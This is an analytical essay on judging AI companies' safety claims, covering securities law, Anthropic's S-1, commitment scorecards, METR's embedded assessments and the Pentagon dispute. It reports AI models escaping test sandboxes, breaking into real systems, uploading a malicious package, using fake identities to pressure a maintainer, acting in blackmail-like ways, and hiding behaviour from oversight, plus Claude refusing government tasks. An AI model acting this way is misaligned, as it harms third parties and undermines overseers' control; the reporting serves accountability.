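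These results depend heavily on how many uncommitted firms would do the same. If delaying a model pleased investors, and 30% of the uncommitted firms did it, the 72% would fall to 46%. Repeating a pledge also adds little evidence, because a firm willing to make it insincerely once will probably do so again.

Nobody knows the real percentages, but a reader can often judge whether an uncommitted company would have acted the same way. A company that cared only about lawsuits and customers might well have paused training for a few days after an incident like OpenAI's in September 2026, but it would have been less likely to pause for eleven days.

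### Where a company says it

Executives can make the same claim in a social media post, an interview, testimony to Congress or an S-1 filing, but the law punishes false claims differently in each. The table gives the main American rules.

| Setting | Main legal risk | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Securities fraud, or deceiving consumers | For fraud, that the speaker knew the claim was false or was reckless; consumer law usually requires only that it was likely to mislead |
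| Interview | The same, plus limits on promoting shares before a sale | The same |
| Testimony to Congress | A crime, with up to five years in prison | The speaker knowingly made a false statement about something important |
| S-1 | Lawsuits by investors against the company, its directors and its banks | A material misstatement or omission; nobody has to prove that the company meant to deceive |

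A social media post can have legal consequences. In 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. But his post was about the price of shares, and a post about how much a company cares for humanity would seldom give anyone grounds to sue.

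The S-1 carries the most risk because investors can recover their losses without proving dishonesty. Suppose Anthropic's filing contained a false statement, and the shares fell from the $83 offer price to $60 when the truth came out. The 980 million shares sold would have lost about $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce its liability by proving that something else caused part of the fall. Directors and banks can also defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

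Even in an S-1, the law covers only material statements, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Courts treat vague praise as immaterial "puffery". In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over JPMorgan Chase's praise of its integrity and risk management, because no reasonable investor would have relied on anything so general. By the same reasoning, "we develop AI responsibly" carries little legal risk, whereas "we tested this model for help with biological weapons before releasing it" could carry a lot if it were false. Opinions fall between the two. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it or leaves out facts that undercut its basis.

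Since 1995, a listed company has generally been safe from private lawsuits over its forecasts if it labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to keep predictions out of its prospectus or add cautions to them. The company can forecast more freely now that its shares trade.

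These rules also explain why companies sometimes stay silent. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing under Rule 135, which lets a company mention a planned share sale but say very little about it. Anthropic (2026) also ended its November notice about the sale with a reminder that it was offering shares only through a prospectus. A company that declines to discuss its prospects in the months around a share sale may just be following its lawyers' advice.

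### When regulators punish false claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser, which paid $225,000. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system to choose investments, but had never done so. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000. Both companies were small and had made specific claims that investigators could check against the product.

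On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but meanwhile ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public.

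Bonta has not proved these claims. The difference between 80 and 27 is damaging if OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list. If it described them only as examples, Bonta has to show that the omission misled people. But "constant oversight" is close to a factual claim that monitoring records could refute, so OpenAI may find it hard to dismiss as puffery.

The cost to OpenAI also depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. The total would be $265,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, if the court counted one violation for each of the 53 undisclosed incidents, but $500 million if it counted one for each of 100,000 Californians who read a misleading assurance.

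### The warnings in Anthropic's S-1

In September 2026, a month before Anthropic's filing became public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would word a risk factor about the end of civilisation. Anthropic worded it carefully, writing that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without appropriate safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full.

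Read literally, this sentence describes what people worry about, so it would be false only if nobody had that worry. Many people do. In September, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Anthropic therefore took almost no legal risk with its most famous sentence, which gives no probability and doesn't commit the company to sharing the concern. Mowshowitz complains about the passive voice and thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot".

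Amodei has been much blunter, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese article about a June interview, gives the same range for the collapse of civilisation. Those are different events, since billions of people might survive a collapse. Nobody can check the estimate without an agreed event and a date.

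Amodei has also argued against treating such a number as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is reasonable, and it means his 10% to 25% is partly a forecast of how people will act. It also makes the estimate harder to refute, because he can credit the precautions if nothing terrible happens.

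The estimate and the filing are consistent, because an executive can believe in a 20% chance of catastrophe and sign a document that only mentions the possibility. But an investor who read only the risk factor would not learn that the chief executive thinks the danger is at least one in ten.

### Why a filing exaggerates some risks

Prospectuses are biased towards warnings. Companies lose almost nothing by adding one, while leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit, so lawyers include nearly everything. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But the second-highest count, 50,400, was for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that hardly anyone considers a threat to civilisation, so the number of words is poor evidence of danger.

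Anthropic's admissions about what had already happened are better evidence. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also wrote that models including its own had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that people had got around its safeguards. Nolan quotes the company's warning that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as they get better at concealing their behaviour.

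The law encourages such admissions, because a company can mislead investors by describing a past event as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on that basis. Alphabet had kept warning of possible security problems without mentioning one it had already found in its Google+ social network. It later paid $350 million to settle.

Rijo found that Anthropic's November 2 amendment to its filing added a warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Eight days later, the company told investors that it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. This dated statement about a published threshold, made under threat of lawsuits, was far more useful to outsiders than another general warning about humanity.

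### Whether catastrophe warnings are marketing

Warnings of catastrophe can help a company in several ways. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Businesses may prefer a supplier that seems to take risk seriously, and Ortutay writes that AI's combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's "main selling point". Frightened governments may pass rules that large companies can afford to follow but small ones can't.

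In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf points out that Amodei called for slower progress while his company was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. The leader of a race benefits if everyone slows down. Karpf's argument holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere person can still propose rules that suit his company. But Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the proposal, which would be odd if it mainly protected Anthropic's lead over them. The proposal might still protect all three companies from newcomers.

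The warnings also create problems for the companies that issue them. Anthropic told investors that its executives' statements had drawn criticism from "influential political figures". According to Stanciuc, it listed investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble with staff visas among the possible results. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out. Bernie Sanders responded to the researcher's resignation in September by promising a bill to ban superintelligence, and Elizabeth Warren used language from the filing to demand more scrutiny of the share sale. A company that has publicly predicted a disaster will also find it harder to argue to a jury that nobody could have foreseen one.

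However, political damage to a company is not always evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic's most damaging dispute with the government, over the Pentagon's use of Claude, was about which uses the company would allow, not its chief executive's predictions.

The warnings began well before Anthropic had anything to sell. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found the company. He also signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, as did many academics with no AI product. He therefore didn't invent the danger for the share sale, but he could still be exaggerating it, because people may emphasize a sincere belief more when it is useful to them.

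In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), published in January, Dario Amodei criticised "doomerism" and complained about sensational voices on social media. By September he was calling for a slowdown and telling CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. A critic might connect the change to the approaching share sale. Amodei's own explanation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is partly that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, a claim outsiders can investigate. METR later used internal data and found a sharp acceleration at Anthropic, so on that point he had a real reason to change his mind.

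In its prospectus, Anthropic gave investors milder warnings about AI than it gives the public. That is hard to reconcile with the simplest marketing theory, that predictions of doom sell shares, because the prospectus would be the obvious place for them. It does fit Max Tegmark's accusation that the company describes the danger of self-improving AI to the public and its commercial advantage to investors. The technology may be both dangerous and commercially valuable, but the change of emphasis still suits the company.

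The strongest evidence of sincerity would be a loss that Anthropic accepted because of its own warning. In June, for example, Amodei said that holding back Mythos, a model able to plan and carry out complete cyberattacks, had cost the company money. According to 虎嗅网, the model had already found 271 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company interested only in sales would have been less likely to accept it. But announcing that a model is too dangerous to release is also very good publicity, and Anthropic may have later recovered some of the lost sales through contracts with worried companies.

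A delay that brought no publicity and let a rival take the customers would be stronger evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings. So would its support for a law that restricted the most capable model first, at a time when Anthropic owned that model. It would be evidence against the company's sincerity if its warnings faded once they began to frighten business customers, or if its sales staff privately assured buyers that the danger was remote. The present evidence suggests that Amodei believes roughly what he says and that his company has learned to profit from it. Neither conclusion settles whether the danger is real. Judging that requires tests of the models and the arguments of people who don't sell them.

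## How past promises and forecasts turned out

Outsiders can often find out what a company did after an executive made a promise, even though they can seldom prove what the executive believed at the time. AI companies have been making public promises and forecasts long enough for researchers to score some of them.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, and report what the models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

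In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed in 363 of the 480 cases and settled the rest with their co-authors.

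| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which has published guidance on meeting commitments like these. Apple signed less than six months before the cut-off date, which partly explains its score.

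The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because with 11 companies at zero and none getting full marks on the three questions, the average could not exceed 20.8%.) They did best on labelling AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no such models and mostly got the points automatically.

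The scores measure what a company has published, not what it does. This is a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. A company with excellent security but nothing about it on its website would get zero, and it might have good reason to keep quiet, since a detailed account of its defences would help thieves.

A score can also be too generous to a company. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, although by then it had disbanded its Superalignment team, which never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Google got one of only two points awarded for empowering trust and safety teams because its documents describe safety assessments before launch, but Frimpong argued that the people responsible for oversight at Google had lost authority. Wang and colleagues chose to give credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with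 it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI's score of 83% means that it had published evidence of some relevant action on 25 of 30 questions, not that it kept 83% of its promises. The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models.

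More recent assessments have covered different questions. For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies had promised them. The highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates ways of governing AI rather than individual companies. Rost's test of accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company did, that an independent body can make the company explain itself, and that the same body can impose consequences. He rates the US regulator of medical devices as strong on this test, since it can recall a product. He finds that the White House commitments had no mechanism for any of the three requirements. Rost was the only rater and asks others to repeat the exercise, but his finding about the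 White House commitments required little fine judgement.

Scores based on 2024 evidence may also be too high for some companies now. The report on broken and weakened safety pledges that Axios described in 2026 covers several of the same companies.

### Altman's "last resort"

Before judging whether someone kept a promise, it helps to check that they made one. In May 2024, Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads as a matter of personal taste, found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and thought of advertising as "a last resort" for OpenAI's business. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT less than two years later, and people have quoted the "last resort" remark against him ever since, although it didn't rule ads out.

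They usually leave out the rest of Altman's answer. He also said he was not ruling out advertising and would accept it if it were the only way to give everyone in the world access to good AI services, but that he would prefer another way if OpenAI could find one.

Altman and OpenAI gradually became more open to advertising. In December 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times that the company was considering ads, then added that it had no active plans for them. In June 2025 Altman said on OpenAI's podcast that he wasn't totally against advertising and quite liked the ads on Instagram, though he thought users would lose trust in ChatGPT if advertisers could pay to change its answers. When OpenAI announced its test of ads in January 2026, he explained that many people wanted to use a lot of AI and didn't want to pay for it.

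This was not a broken promise, because Altman had kept the option open from the start. It was closer to a preference and a forecast that OpenAI would probably find something better. The forecast was wrong, and advertising was not a "last resort" either. Two months after announcing the test, OpenAI raised $122 billion. By September advertising was bringing in about 2% of its revenue, far too little to have kept the free version open. OpenAI could have kept subsidising free users for a while, or limited their use more strictly. In its defence, the company was losing a great deal of money, most of its users paid nothing, and an advertising business takes years to build.

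Someone trying in 2024 to predict OpenAI's behaviour would have done better to focus on the circumstances in which Altman said he would accept ads than on his distaste for them. It was already likely that most ChatGPT users would never subscribe.

OpenAI promised in 2026 that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers. The promise addresses what had bothered Altman at Harvard, and it is specific enough to test. Researchers could repeatedly ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, and see whether advertisers' products come up more often in those with ads. Any difference would need explaining, but finding none would be only moderately reassuring, because OpenAI could favour advertisers in both kinds of account.

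### Whether executives' forecasts were hype

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Company leaders, whose predictions many people discount because the leaders are selling something, were slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else underestimated AI. AI experts were too cautious, and the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, missed by the most.

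Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

Forecasters had done better before progress sped up in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which people predicted AI's scores on various tests by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also fairly close on programming and computer use, but they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

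That surprised specialists as well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's evaluators did not expect to find much acceleration when they went into Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR eventually estimated a speed-up of about 2 times.

Discounting a company's forecast can produce a bigger error than the exaggeration it is meant to correct. Suppose an executive predicts that a model will score 80% on a test, and a sceptical reader halves that to 40%. If the model scores 75%, the executive was wrong by 5 points and the reader by 35.

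AI executives see unreleased models and the results of unfinished training runs, sometimes months before anyone else, so they deserve the most attention when they predict what their own technology will do in the next year or so. But they can still be too optimistic. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn he could point to teams at Anthropic where this was true, but it was far from true of programmers in general. He was roughly right about the technology but overestimated how fast the rest of the world would adopt it.

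Eighteen months is also a short record, and progress accelerated during it. Anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will seem right at such a time, whether or not they had good reasons. We can't learn much from Todd's results about the grander predictions, such as universal prosperity or the end of most diseases, because their dates haven't arrived.

Accurate forecasts don't make a leader's promises about conduct more credible. Keeping a promise to delay a dangerous model requires a willingness to lose money, and executives who understand the technology well enough to predict next year's benchmark results aren't necessarily more willing to do that than others. Anthropic's leaders were right to expect very fast progress, but they also dropped the company's promise to pause. The two are connected, because a company loses more from each week of delay when its competitors are improving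 quickly, which can make a promise to pause harder to keep.

### Letting outsiders in

Published documents can't settle most questions about conduct, so some companies now let outside evaluators examine their internal records. The most ambitious arrangement is to embed assessors inside the company, with agreed rights to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

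The Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks. OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

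An assessor's usefulness to the public depends on what the company can remove from a report or block from publication. These terms have varied widely, even for the same assessor at the same company.

| Assessment | What the assessors can see | Can the company block publication? | What it can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's report on misalignment | The internal version of the report | Yes | Any part (Anthropic removed nothing) |
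| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's pace | Internal data and staff interviews | Not stated | Any non-public information (Anthropic removed most of the key evidence) |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | No, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

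*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had the veto listed in the first row. It adds that Anthropic did not use the veto and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this one review, but a company with a veto over every review could block the damaging ones, and the public would see only the mild ones. Giving up the veto is therefore a substantial improvement, as is METR's right to say in public whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

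Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are less of a problem than they might be. Donors pay for METR's work, and in August METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. It accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture, another evaluator Anthropic has chosen, is a harder case because it also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude.

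In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

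The objection about authority is correct. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank, whereas METR can only publish, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. The objection about independence is reasonable in principle, but METR has published criticism that an evaluator trying to please its hosts would probably have withheld. In May, METR (2026) concluded that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a small, badly framed staff survey. METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

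METR's need for access creates a subtler danger. It acknowledged in November that criticising a company's redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. An evaluator in that position might soften a few sentences without being asked, and outsiders couldn't tell.

A company can also choose who tests its models. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. The refusal came in the same month that Amodei called for embedded evaluators across the industry. The two positions are compatible, but outside testing is a weaker check when the company can decline it.

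### What METR found at Anthropic

The first big test of this kind of access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff into the company for eleven weeks. They studied internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, and held about 15 interviews.

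METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

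METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a month and now makes two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the additional unit. The estimate covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the cause.

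METR also compared these findings with what Anthropic had told the public in August. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version differed. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

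"Less than 2" is a true but poor description of 1.97. Readers of the public report would have thought the company was comfortably below the threshold, while readers of the private report would have known that it might already have crossed it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's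 models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic chose its August wording to stay below the threshold in its own policy. Its staff were uncertain, and a company bent on hiding the figure would not have shown the private report to METR and then let METR publish the comparison. But Anthropic did have a reason to understate how fast it was moving, because a higher figure would have crossed that threshold. People who suspect AI companies of hype expect them to exaggerate their speed instead. Before adjusting a company's figure for bias, it helps to find out what the company would have to do if the figure were higher.

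The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including measures of progress in its training methods and details of what might slow it down. It said the information could help other developers speed up, which is a legitimate concern, though the redactions also protect its trade secrets. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, the company refused to give even the committee the full report. In its reply of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company "broadly" agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

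The public can't check METR's estimate, but two parties with different interests agree on it. METR had seen the evidence and had no product to sell. Anthropic did not dispute the finding, though it had just been told that its own report understated the problem.

As part of the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of deciding which experiments count as safety work. It is still a pity, because OpenAI's unkept promise to its Superalignment team was about this kind of division, and outsiders learned of the shortfall only because half a dozen people talked to a journalist.

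### When a company publishes bad news

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have downloaded it.

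In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, rather than blaming only the mistake in the set-up. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

Admissions like these are more believable than good news, because a company seldom invents a story that makes its product look dangerous and its testing look careless. An AI company can gain a little from looking powerful, but customers don't want a supplier whose software breaks into other people's computers. The disclosures are therefore good evidence that the break-ins happened. They are weaker evidence that there were only four, because Anthropic had reasons to disclose these even if it wouldn't have disclosed everything. The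 organisations affected might have found the intrusions in their own records, and Anthropic was about to sell shares, so hiding an incident from investors could have brought lawsuits.

Meta and Google acknowledged that their own models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. Their admissions make Anthropic's account more plausible and suggest that the problem was not limited to Claude, but they don't verify what Claude did.

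The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident that Anthropic did not count among its four. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during one of the institute's own tests and used them to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic has confirmed this account, and the institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

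The finding that the models did not try to hide their actions in the other four cases is much harder to confirm. A victim can establish that someone broke in, but only a person with the full records of the model's reasoning can judge whether it was trying to deceive anyone, and Anthropic holds those records. METR showed that outsiders can do such work when it briefly and independently investigated how OpenAI's agents had reasoned and worked together in their attack on Hugging Face. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is also allowed to publish assessments of incidents there.

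## How to read a company's response to a government

Outsiders can't examine what officials and AI companies tell each other in private the way METR's researchers can read Anthropic's records of what a model did. Each side describes these exchanges in public, and each has something to gain from its own version. A company might present a government order as its own choice to look responsible, or blame a government for a choice the company made itself.

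### Five questions and four kinds of source

A company's statement is easier to interpret once readers know what the government did and what the company could have refused. People tend to start with the statement because it is usually the easiest thing to find.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What did the government do, and under which legal power? | An order, a contract term, a request or a threat, and the law behind it |
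| What was the company free to refuse? | Legal penalties, but also contracts and permissions that officials could withhold |
| What did the company do? | Releases, withdrawals, signatures, lawsuits and payments |
| What did it say? | The exact words, and which request or accusation they leave unanswered |
| Who gains from each version? | Customers, voters, investors or rivals who would react differently to each one |

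The best source is the order or contract, which shows what officials demanded and which law they used, but seldom why. Court records come next, because each side can challenge the other's evidence and lying under oath is a crime. A judge's opinion includes only some of that evidence, so the dissent is worth reading too. A company's statement ranks lower because the company chose what to leave out, but people can hold the company to what it said. Anonymous briefings come last because readers can't tell whether the source works for the company, the agency or a competitor, though they are sometimes the only way the public learns of a secret request.

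### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, under a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

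In his public refusal, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It had also threatened to make the company drop its limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Hegseth carried out the first threat on March 3, under a 2018 law on federal purchases of information technology. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April.

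Anthropic was therefore legally free to refuse the contract term. Refusing would normally have meant losing only the contract. Because of the designation, it also meant losing sales to other companies that work for the Pentagon.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals court opinion that accepted the government's argument, gives the fullest public account of it. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it so that it fails to work as the user needs. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users.

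The government also pointed to an incident during a military operation. According to a memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

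This is a serious argument. If a planning tool ran on Claude and a new version declined a request halfway through a rescue because the request resembled target selection, the commander would be in the same trouble whatever Anthropic's intentions. The Pentagon also argued that Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add prohibitions.

Anthropic gave two reasons for its limits. Amodei wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of someone's life. The surveillance he feared might be lawful, so "any lawful use" would give little protection against it.

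In court, Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. The judges replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one. Anthropic's lawyer also argued that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is Anthropic's best point, because the law allows an exclusion only when less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority answered that contractors use Claude too, and that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every use by every contractor.

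The timing fits the government's account less well. The Pentagon claimed that the matter was too urgent to give Anthropic advance notice, but it allowed up to 180 days, until early September, to remove Claude. Replacing software in military systems takes time, so the matter could still have been urgent. But Hegseth could have spent a few of those days hearing the company's response. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its brief that the formal determination was dated March 3 and that it received it on March 19.

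### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Federal court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An older statute on defence purchases, with a narrower definition of risk | The 2018 law |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
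| Why the government acted | To punish protected speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

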